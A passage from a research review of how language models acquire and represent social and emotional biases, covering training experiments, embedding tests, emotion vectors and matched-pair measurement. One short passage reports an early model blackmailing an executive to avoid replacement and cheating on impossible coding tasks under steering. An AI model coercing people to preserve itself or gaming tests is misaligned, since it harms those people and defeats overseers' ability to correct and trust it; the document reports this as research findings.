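Training is partly random because a seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Their overall scores on CrowS-Pairs were similar, from 48.8% to 52.8%. Scores for single categories varied much more, by up to 19 points for stereotypes about physical appearance and by almost nine points for religion on StereoSet.

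The study also compared 25 models that had the same design but different mixtures of pretraining text. Their overall scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. The effects of particular changes were inconsistent:

- Leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions.
- Keeping only the tenth of the pages that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.
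- A mixture of three quarters DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and one quarter Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than either corpus on its own (61.9% and 61.0%).

Some of this inconsistency is probably chance. The StereoSet religion scores varied by 11.4 points across the 25 text mixtures, not much more than the 8.9 points across the ten seeds. StereoSet has only 79 examples about religion, so each one moves the score by more than a point.

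All 25 mixtures also came from ordinary web pages, books, code and similar sources. If most of these sources associate groups with traits in similar ways, swapping one for another should make little difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone deliberately changed how the text describes a group.

### After post-training

The final rows of the table of CrowS-Pairs scores suggest that post-training leaves the associations in place. However, an unchanged score could hide a change in how the model produces it. The researchers therefore used activation patching, which moves activations from one run of a model into another, on stereotypes about gender, race and profession. The procedure has three steps:

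1. In a clean run, the model processes a stereotyped sentence and its counterpart, and the researchers record its activations and how strongly it prefers the stereotype.
2. In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the word for the group. This disrupts the information that triggers the preference.
3. In a patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one of the recorded activations.

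If $D$ is the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence in each run, the effect of the restored activation is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means that this one activation fully restores the original preference, and 0 means that it restores none of it.

In cross-model patching, the recorded activation comes from a different model. The researchers put activations from pretrained versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 into the post-trained versions, and vice versa. These activations restored the preference about as well as the model's own. Post-training had apparently kept the stereotypes in the same places and in a form that worked in both versions.

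This is less surprising given how little post-training changed the models. The typical similarity between the pretrained and post-trained parameters, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, was 0.995 for OLMo 2, 0.9999 for Qwen2.5 and 0.987 for Llama 3.2. The strength of the preferences still changed somewhat. For professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

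All of this evidence concerns stereotypes in general rather than emotions. Training applies the same loss to "afraid" as to "lazy", so it is reasonable to infer that emotional associations also appear early, but nobody has shown this with the same methods. The models studied had at most 13 billion parameters, and those in the patching experiment had only 1 to 1.5 billion. Leading commercial models are much larger and have far more post-training. The two tests also compare the probabilities of ready-made sentences, so a model's scores could stay the same while its answers to users changed a great deal.

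### News articles and emotions

A stronger test of the text's influence is to change the text and see whether the model changes too. In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) trained five pretrained models further on news and compared the emotions each model associated with 382 social groups before and after. Ten of the groups were religious, including Muslims, Hindus, Catholics and atheists.

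To measure which emotions a model associates with a group, researchers used five templates such as "Why are Muslims so [blank]?" and took the 200 words the model ranked as most likely to fill each blank. They looked these words up in a dictionary that links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. A group's score for fear, for example, is the share of its words that the dictionary links to fear. The group's ten scores, one for each emotion and sentiment, make up its emotion profile.

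These profiles mix emotions attributed to a group (as when a model completes the template with "angry") with emotions toward the group (as when it answers "filthy"). The templates also assume that the group has some notable trait, so they may draw out more stereotypes than ordinary text would.

Choenni and colleagues took 4,354 articles from each of five news sources: the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian*, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart. They trained a separate copy of each model on each source, with a single pass through the articles. Then they compared how similar each group's profile was to those of the other groups before and after the extra training. A correlation of 1 means that the pattern of similarities stayed the same, and 0 means that no trace of the old pattern remained. These are the averages for the ten religious groups, calculated from the published changes:

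| Model | *New Yorker* | *Guardian* | Reuters | Fox News | Breitbart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| BART | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| XLM-R | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Training on a few thousand articles changed the emotions that most of the models associated with religions, and shifts in the stereotypes were visible after about 1,000 articles. RoBERTa changed least, perhaps because having ten times as much pretraining text as BERT made its associations more stable. But BART had the same pretraining text as RoBERTa and changed much more.

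Choenni and colleagues give examples of the direction in which the emotions moved, which the correlations don't show. Training RoBERTa on Reuters weakened the emotions, while training it on the *Guardian* or Fox News led to anger toward similar groups. Fear accompanied the anger more often with Fox News, and disgust more often with the *Guardian*, as in the profiles for Christians and for Iraq. Words for the police included "cold", "unreliable" and "deadly" after training on the *New Yorker*, and "polite", "loyal" and "cautious" after training on Fox News.

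The experiment shows that emotion profiles can change quickly, but it is weaker evidence that models learn each newspaper's own attitudes. Any further training changes a model somewhat, and the study had no comparison model trained on articles unrelated to these groups. It also reports only one result for each combination of model and source, so the effect of chance is unknown. The researchers warn that they picked only a few interesting examples and that firm conclusions about the newspapers would need more thorough research.

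### Partisan posts with and without hostility

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, studied how models write about "us" and "them". They also removed particular kinds of sentences from the training text. Each model completed sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" until it had produced about 1,000 usable sentences with each opening, and a classifier labelled them positive, neutral or negative.

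Their test gives two ratios. Ingroup solidarity is the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive, divided by the same odds for a "They are" sentence. Outgroup hostility is the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative, divided by the same odds for a "We are" sentence. A ratio of 1 means no bias. Sentences from four large web corpora, written mostly by people, already had ratios of about 1.7 on both measures. Most of the 56 models in the study had ratios above 1, and Hu and colleagues (2024) found the same in nearly all the base models when they extended the test to 77 models.

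The researchers then trained 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families with one pass through Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Ingroup solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and outgroup hostility rose from 1.82 to 6.50. After training on Republican posts, one GPT-2 model generated the sentence "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." Even the BLOOMZ models, which had already been trained to follow instructions and had shown no significant hostility before, became more hostile.

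For the smallest GPT-2 model, Hu and colleagues prepared seven versions of the posts. One contained everything. The others left out half or all of the positive sentences about "us", of the negative sentences about "them", or of both. The results depended heavily on how much they removed:

- With half of either kind removed, both biases stayed close to the level produced by the full text.
- With all of either kind removed, the biases fell further.
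- With all of both kinds removed, the biases were similar to those of the original GPT-2 or lower, and ingroup solidarity almost disappeared.

This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the versions differed only in the sentences that the researchers removed. However, removing half of the negative sentences about "them" reduced outgroup hostility only slightly. On the simplest version of the frequency argument, it should have roughly halved the hostility, because it halved the odds that a sentence about "them" was negative. One possible reason is that the filter used a rule-based sentiment tool, which would miss many insults that contain no obviously negative word. Another is that the remaining posts expressed the same attitude in other ways.

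The effect of removing praise for "us" suggests that a filter aimed only at hostile text would leave part of the bias in place, since a difference between groups can come from warmth toward one as well as hostility toward another. But "they" names no particular group, and the classifier measured only sentiment, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing fearful sentences about Muslims would reduce fear of Muslims in a model's output.

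### Retraining from scratch

In both experiments, researchers gave extra training to an existing model. Hu and colleagues chose this method because pretraining a set of models on altered text would have taken too much computation. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) reduced the computation by using very small corpora. Their models resemble BERT but learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. One training run takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

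The bias measure was the average of the model's scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. When the model was trained on the unaltered corpus, its bias rose early and then levelled off, while its grasp of grammar and everyday facts kept improving. OLMo 2 showed a similar pattern, although the two models differ in size and design.

Trhlik and colleagues then changed the corpus before training. In one experiment, they added a copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, with the gender reversed, so that "She was crying" would also appear as "He was crying". This clearly reduced the bias score. As a control, they added the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences, which reduced the score only slightly, so the benefit came mainly from balancing the genders and not from the larger corpus. The benefit also recurred with four random seeds.

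In another experiment, they deleted the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful, and bias fell significantly. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences instead reduced the model's general ability by about as much, but reduced its bias less. They also had Llama 3.3, a much larger model, rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest the rewrites may have introduced Llama's own biases. Much of the bias may also have been in what the sentences claimed, which polite wording would preserve.

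These are the most direct tests of whether pretraining text causes bias, because only that text changed. But the models are tiny, and the tests measure stereotypes rather than emotions. Trhlik and colleagues say that promising methods still need checking in larger models. BERT-like models also fill in hidden words, whereas current chatbots predict the next one.

### How much comes from pretraining?

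Post-training left the stereotypes in OLMo 2 almost unchanged, even though a few thousand articles can change a model's emotional associations. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, on each of two collections of instructions and answers, Tulu 2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, producing 12 models.

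They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning. In the framing effect, for example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with a 10% death rate. Only a few of the 32, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, concern social groups. Models trained on the same collection of instructions should have similar biases if the instructions mattered most, while models built from the same pretrained model should have similar biases if pretraining mattered most.

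The models' origin mattered more than their instructions. The researchers compared the two using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of each group resemble one another more than they resemble the other group. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by origin, 0.028 by instructions and 0.014 at random. All three scores are low, so even models of the same origin differed considerably. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

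The results for individual biases show that both pretraining and instruction training contributed. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort logical judgements, the pretrained models scored near zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), and clear biases appeared only after instruction training (−0.32 and 0.50). When the researchers swapped the instruction collections, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones, so the pretrained model largely determined the direction of the bias.

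In this experiment, "pretraining" covers the models' size and design as well as their text. OLMo and T5 differ in all three, and any of these differences could explain why their biases differ. Choenni and colleagues found little or no correlation between the emotion profiles of the base and large versions of the same model, which had learned from the same text. This is direct evidence that text isn't the only influence. Itzhak and colleagues also used a form of fine-tuning that adds a limited set of new parameters, which may have limited how much the instructions could change.

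Thaler and colleagues found a larger effect of post-training. They compared the pretrained OLMo 7B with two post-trained versions, generating more than three million texts about the 220 occupations. The pretrained model's balance of men and women closely followed the balance in Dolma. The post-trained versions wrote about women more often, but still tended to place them in stereotypically female jobs. Part of the change may come from the prompts, because the pretrained model continued unfinished sentences while the post-trained versions answered questions.

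The difference from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* also depends on what each study measured. Thaler and colleagues examined text that the models wrote, which post-training is largely meant to change. The tests of OLMo 2 compared the probabilities of fixed sentences, which post-training is less directly meant to change. Hu and colleagues likewise found a partial effect on written text. In pairs of models of the same size, those with instruction training showed less hostility toward "them", but not significantly less favour toward "us".

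The content of later training seems to matter more than the fact that it comes later. Tulu 2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan consists of more than 1,000 language tasks. Neither was assembled to change how a model writes about social groups, so both would be expected to leave most of those associations unchanged. News articles and partisan posts constantly describe groups, and training on them changed the associations within a single pass. Most of the associations therefore begin in pretraining, but later training can change them when its text often describes social groups.

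## How are emotions and groups represented inside a model?

If a model has learned to connect Muslims with fear, the connection should appear in the numbers it computes for those words. Some researchers measure how pleasant or unpleasant a group's representation is. Newer work finds separate directions for emotions such as fear and anger, but mostly leaves out social groups.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

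Word2vec represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan turned this measure into the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on a psychological test of how readily people pair names with pleasant or unpleasant words. The WEAT uses two sets of group words, $X$ and $Y$, a set of pleasant words $A$ and a set of unpleasant words $B$. The association of a single word $w$ is

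$$s(w)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the two groups:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{SD}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

SD is the sample standard deviation, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | $s(w)$ |
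|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| church | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Muslim | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| mosque | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The Christian words average 0.25 and the Muslim words 0.05, a difference of 0.20. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.129, gives an effect size $d$ of about 1.55, above the 0.8 conventionally considered large.

However, $d$ measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, not how strong the associations are. If every value in the last column were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.55. A permutation test checks how often a random division of the same words would produce a difference at least as large. Four words can form two labelled pairs in only six ways, so even the most extreme division would occur at random one time in six, and real tests need more words.

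Using the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), Caliskan and colleagues found that the vectors for European American names were closer to those for pleasant words than the vectors for African American names were. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that although the test can confirm a stereotype, a low score doesn't prove that none exists. The test is also limited by its use of fixed vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context.

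### Valence in models that use context

*Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context* (Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan, 2023) measures bias by putting group words before the neutral word "person" and recording how a language model's activations for "person" change.

They also replaced the cosine, which works poorly in a model's upper layers because a few very large numbers unrelated to meaning can dominate it. Their method has four steps:

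1. The model processes 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "sunrise", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "vomit" and "prison", one at a time.
2. A linear classifier finds the boundary that separates the two sets of activations by the widest margin. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the valence direction, $u$.
3. The model processes a phrase such as "a young thin … female person", and the researchers record the activations for "person", $v$.
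4. They project $v$ onto $u$ by calculating $\frac{v\cdot u}{u\cdot u}$. A higher value means a more pleasant association.

In the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the valence direction's scores for 399 words had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant those words are. The correlation for the cosine method was 0.56.

Each phrase contained one word from each of 12 opposing pairs, which gave $2^{12}$, or 4,096, phrases. For each pair, the effect size is the difference between the average projections of the two halves, divided by the standard deviation of all the projections. A positive value means that "person" was more pleasant after the first word of the pair. These are the results for six pairs, with averages calculated from the published values:

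| Pair | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender, transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Affluent, destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Heterosexual, homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| White, black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Male, female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
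| Christian, Muslim | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.63 | 0.01 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

Transgender, destitute and homosexual people scored worst. The result for sexual orientation is the most consistent, while the high average for gender identity comes mainly from ALBERT and RoBERTa. "Cisgender" is also about 20 times rarer than "transgender" in English books, which may affect how well a model represents it. The result for social class is less surprising because destitution is itself unpleasant.

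For religion, three of the five models associated "Muslim" with more pleasantness than "Christian". The largest reversal was in RoBERTa, where the valence direction matched human ratings least well (a correlation of 0.48 in the top layer). T5's near-zero effect size for religion is more puzzling, because T5 was trained on C4, where Kadan and colleagues found that fear's share was more than twice as high for Muslims as for Christians.

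The result for GPT-Neo also depended on the phrases. In a second experiment, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used shorter phrases with five group words in every possible order. Of the most pleasant tenth of these phrases, 65% contained "Christian" and 35% contained "Muslim", reversing the small difference in the first experiment. In the most unpleasant tenth, the two words were about equally common, and more than 99% of the phrases contained "homosexual".

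These results show that an imbalance in the training text doesn't always produce a matching difference in how a model represents a group. They don't rule out a link between Muslims and fear, because they come from one word for each religion in an artificial list of adjectives, and valence can't distinguish fear from sadness or disgust.

*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same projection to four newer models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and measured valence before and after asking each model to check its understanding of a phrase for stereotypes. The request reduced the variance of the projections across phrases by an average of 73% to 88%, depending on the model, but the effect size for individual pairs shrank in only 53% to 70% of cases.

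Part of this discrepancy may come from the formula. The effect size divides the gap between two groups by the overall spread, so it stays the same if the gap and the spread both shrink by half. Some cases that Zhang and colleagues describe as amplified bias could therefore involve a smaller absolute gap. Their evidence from the models' answers doesn't have this problem. After the request, Llama 3 moved to a neutral answer for 86.5% of the prompts about heterosexual people but only 48.1% of those about homosexual people.

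### Emotion vectors

Researchers need a separate direction for each emotion to distinguish fear from other unpleasant ones. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found such directions, which they call emotion vectors, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a leading commercial model from Anthropic.

They started with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character experienced the emotion, 205,200 stories in all. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for all the stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

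$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar h_k$$

Subtracting the overall mean removes what the stories share, such as topics and style, and leaves what is specific to one emotion. As a precaution, the researchers also removed the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral conversations.

The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotion words. When a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, although little else in the prompt changed. This vector also raised the probability of tokens such as "panic" and "terror". Across all 171 vectors, the largest source of variation corresponded to valence and the next largest roughly to arousal, or intensity.

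Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by having the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations while it processed half of the activities. The "hostile" vector lowered the scores of those activities by 303 points on average, and the "blissful" vector raised them by 212. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had been evenly matched, the model would choose the steered one about 15% of the time with "hostile" and 77% with "blissful".

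The added vector was half as large as the model's typical activations, so the experiment shows that emotion vectors can change choices but doesn't measure how much they do so in ordinary use. In another test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Adding a "desperate" vector a tenth as strong as those in the preference test raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%.

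In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the "desperate" vector made cheating more common, sometimes without any sign of desperation in the model's text. Affective bias could work the same way. If a group's name activated a fear vector, a model might assess a job applicant from that group differently without expressing fear in its text.

### Whose emotion do the vectors represent?

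A story can contain several characters with different emotions, so a model needs a way to track which emotion belongs to which character. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each one's emotion independently. They then calculated separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion.

The vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotions. A speaker's fear had almost the same vector whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and this held when the researchers renamed them "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore represents the current speaker's fear separately from the other speaker's, but has no special fear vector for any one character. The original vectors from the stories were closer to those for the current speaker.

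The vectors are also mostly "local", meaning that they represent the emotion that matters for understanding the present token and predicting the next ones, and don't persistently track how any one character feels. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter summary for general readers, gives the example that when Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow a character's emotions and may return to Claude's when the story ends.

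The researchers searched for a lasting representation of a character's emotion. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention their feelings. Depending on the type of dialogue, it identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded it had probably learned peculiarities of its training examples.

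A model can recover a character's emotion when it becomes relevant. In 16 test passages, two people felt different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm person, the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers. The model can do this through attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

### Pretraining and post-training

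Sofroniew and colleagues compared the activity of the same vectors before and after post-training. The patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "spiteful" less active. The shifts on the two kinds of prompt had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that post-training changed the model's emotional tone in much the same way whatever the subject.

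If the same applies to social groups, post-training could reduce a model's overall level of fear without reducing its bias. For example, fear could fall equally for sentences about Muslims and Christians, leaving the gap between them unchanged. However, the study tested prompts about situations such as flattery and the replacement of an AI model, and did not compare social groups.

The study also assumed that the vectors kept their meaning during post-training. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) provides some evidence that they originate in pretraining. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with no post-training, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The main direction again correlated with human ratings of valence, at 0.72 compared with 0.81 in Claude.

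Some of this structure was present before the first layer, in the fixed vectors Gemma uses to represent each token, where the correlation with valence was 0.48. A word can therefore have emotional associations before the model has used any context.

### Emotion circuits

Emotion vectors show what a model represents, but not which parts of the model produce an emotional reply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for those parts in a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They studied anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, using everyday situations such as submitting a report at work.

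Researchers ranked neurons (individual computing units) and attention heads (the components that carry out attention) by how much each contributed to an emotion's direction. Switching off the two to four highest-ranked neurons in each layer greatly weakened the emotion, while switching off many more had little further effect. Switching off random neurons did almost nothing. The researchers then combined the most important neurons and heads across all layers into a "circuit" for each emotion. Stimulating a circuit produced a reply in the intended emotional style 99.65% of the time, compared with 91.22% for steering with a vector.

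Wang and colleagues found that the circuits for different emotions overlapped little in their neurons (0.056 on average) but much more in their attention heads (0.454). This fits the idea that a model could link a group to fear without linking it equally to anger. But they studied the tone of the model's replies, not how it represents fear of a group or fear felt by the group's members.

The results also varied between models. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for the four negative emotions. When asked to express negative emotions, the model still did so at least 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training made negative steering less effective, but they didn't test this explanation.

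Information that researchers find in a model can play little part in its answers. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models. Using only these directions, a simple classifier separated positive tweets from negative ones with 89% accuracy for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. But when the researchers removed the directions, the models' own accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions with a matching effect on the activations. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Finding a fear component in a model's representation of a group would therefore not show that the component affects what the model writes.

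### How a group's name could call up fear

Emotion vectors are local, so a model may link Muslims with fear without activating a fear vector at every mention of Muslims. The link could arise in at least three ways.

The activations at the word "Muslim" might point partly in the direction of the "afraid" vector. Hollowell's result for fixed token vectors makes this plausible. In a model that predicts the next token, these activations can't depend on later words, so an "afraid" component when the word starts a sentence would reflect a general association between the word and fear.

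A model may not activate an emotion vector until the emotion becomes relevant. In "The Muslim man sat down beside her, and she felt", the fear vector might stay inactive until "felt", when attention could retrieve what the model has learned about "Muslim". A researcher who measured only the activations for "Muslim" would miss the link between the group and fear.

A group's name might change how a model interprets an event. The model might treat "The man left his bag on the train" as forgetfulness, but as a threat if the man is described as Muslim. The group's name would then work like the dose of Tylenol, which changed the emotional meaning of the rest of the prompt.

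In all three cases, an active "afraid" vector would not show who is afraid. The separate vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker help identify that person in a dialogue, but neither represents the person or group that someone fears.

These routes are inferences from experiments on other subjects. The passages about two people stated how each person felt, but a stereotype would have to come from the model's parameters, and the same mechanism may not retrieve it.

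### The missing measurement

No published study appears to project the names of social groups onto emotion vectors in a recent model. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they measured only valence. *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (2025) examines religion, violence and geography inside language models, but none of these is an emotion. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) studies emotions in detail but doesn't compare demographic groups.

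One result from Sofroniew and colleagues involves a word for a social group. "Gay" is among the five tokens that the "angry" vector makes least likely, alongside "exciting" and "adventure". This is probably because of the word's older meaning, "cheerful", so the result is weak evidence about attitudes to gay people.

A direct test could use OLMo 2, because its training text is public. Researchers would first extract vectors for fear, anger, sadness, disgust and joy from both the pretrained and the post-trained versions, using stories that do not mention religion. Otherwise the fear vector might already contain information about Muslims, and the test would be circular.

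The next step would be to write many matched pairs that separate emotion toward a group from emotion attribution:

- "The Muslim man sat down beside her. She felt" tests emotion toward the man.
- "The Muslim man sat down beside her. He felt" tests the emotion attributed to him.

Each sentence would have a counterpart with "Christian" in place of "Muslim", and others would use personal names. For $n$ pairs, the average difference in fear at a given point in the sentence is

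$$\Delta_{\text{fear}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{Muslim}}-h_i^{\text{Christian}}\right)\cdot\frac{v_{\text{fear}}}{\lVert v_{\text{fear}}\rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations in the $i$th pair, and the fraction is the fear vector scaled to length 1. Comparing $\Delta_{\text{fear}}$ with the same measure for sadness, anger and disgust would show whether the difference is specific to fear or reflects unpleasantness in general.

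Researchers should measure an emotion vector's activation at the group's name, at the word "felt" and averaged over the words between them, rather than only at the token where it is strongest. In Hollowell's study, more than half of the emotion vectors were most active on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Even when a document contained the name of the emotion, activation peaked on that word only 6% of the time. Vectors for closely related emotions, such as "frightened" and "scared", also responded most strongly to nearly the same passages, so it would be safer to average them.

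To test cause and effect, the researchers could remove the fear component from the activations and check whether "afraid" becomes less likely after "She felt". They should compare the result with the effect of removing random directions that change the activations by the same amount, as Khan and colleagues did. To find where in the sentence the fear comes from, they could use activation patching, as *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* did for stereotypes.

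If the fear gap appeared at "felt" but not at "Muslim", the model would probably be retrieving the association only when it had to predict an emotion word. If removing the fear component left the probability of "afraid" unchanged, the vector would reflect the bias but not cause it. Repeating the test for many groups would show whether groups mentioned more often alongside fear in OLMo 2's training text also have larger fear gaps inside the model.

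## How is affective bias measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Most evidence of affective bias comes from model outputs, because researchers can test them without access to a model's activations. The usual method is the matched-pair test, in which researchers change only the group mentioned in a sentence and compare the model's two predictions. To get enough pairs, they often use templates, which are sentences with blanks for a person and an emotion.

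### Matched pairs in 219 systems

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 systems. Earlier studies had each tested only one or two. They wrote 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", and filled the [person] blank with phrases such as "my daughter" or with first names common among African Americans or European Americans. The resulting 8,640 sentences are called the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

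The systems came from a competition in which 50 teams predicted the intensity of an emotion in tweets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams also had to run their systems on these sentences, but didn't learn what the sentences were for until the competition ended, so they couldn't tune their systems to pass the test.

For each system, Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a paired t-test to check whether the differences between matched scores leaned consistently in one direction. A result is usually considered significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference, is below 0.05. With 438 tests (219 systems, each tested for gender and race), about 22 would pass that threshold by chance. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

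These are the numbers of systems in each category for race:

| Prediction | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The direction of the bias is clear, but the differences are small on average. In the systems with significant bias, the average difference was at most 0.03 for gender and less for race, though the largest difference for any single pair was 0.34.

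A significant result in this test means that a difference is consistent, even if it is small. On the gender pairs for anger, the 12 systems with no significant bias had average gaps of about 0.04, compared with 0.02 or less in the others, but their gaps were not significant because they went in both directions. Most of the systems without significant bias also did poorly on the real tweets, so a system can pass the test because its predictions are erratic.

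The researchers also tested their own simple system, trained only on the competition's labelled tweets. It gave slightly higher scores to European American names for all four emotions, whereas most competitors gave them lower scores for anger, fear and sadness. The competitors' bias may therefore have come from other resources, such as word vectors, although a different learning method can also reverse a bias in the data.

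Some templates attribute an emotion to a member of a group ("Latoya feels angry") and others express an emotion toward one ("Latoya made me feel angry"), but the published results combine the two. The systems had learned to predict the emotion of a tweet's writer, so the right score for "Latoya feels angry" is unclear.

### Three formulas

Kadan and colleagues used matched pairs to test emotion detectors built from the pretrained models BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5. Each detector assigns probabilities to anger, fear, joy and sadness that add up to 1. The emotion with the highest probability becomes the label, and its probability is the intensity score.

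**Demographic parity** compares how often two groups receive a given label:

$$\text{DP}(e)=\frac{P(\text{label }e\mid g_1)}{P(\text{label }e\mid g_2)}$$

Here $g_2$ is whichever group receives label $e$ more often, so the ratio is never above 1. A value of 1 means both groups receive the label equally often, and Kadan and colleagues count any ratio below 0.80 as biased. Because the smaller number always goes on top, the ratio doesn't show which group received the label more often.

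**Average intensity difference** compares the scores $s_i$ of the two sentences in each of $N$ pairs:

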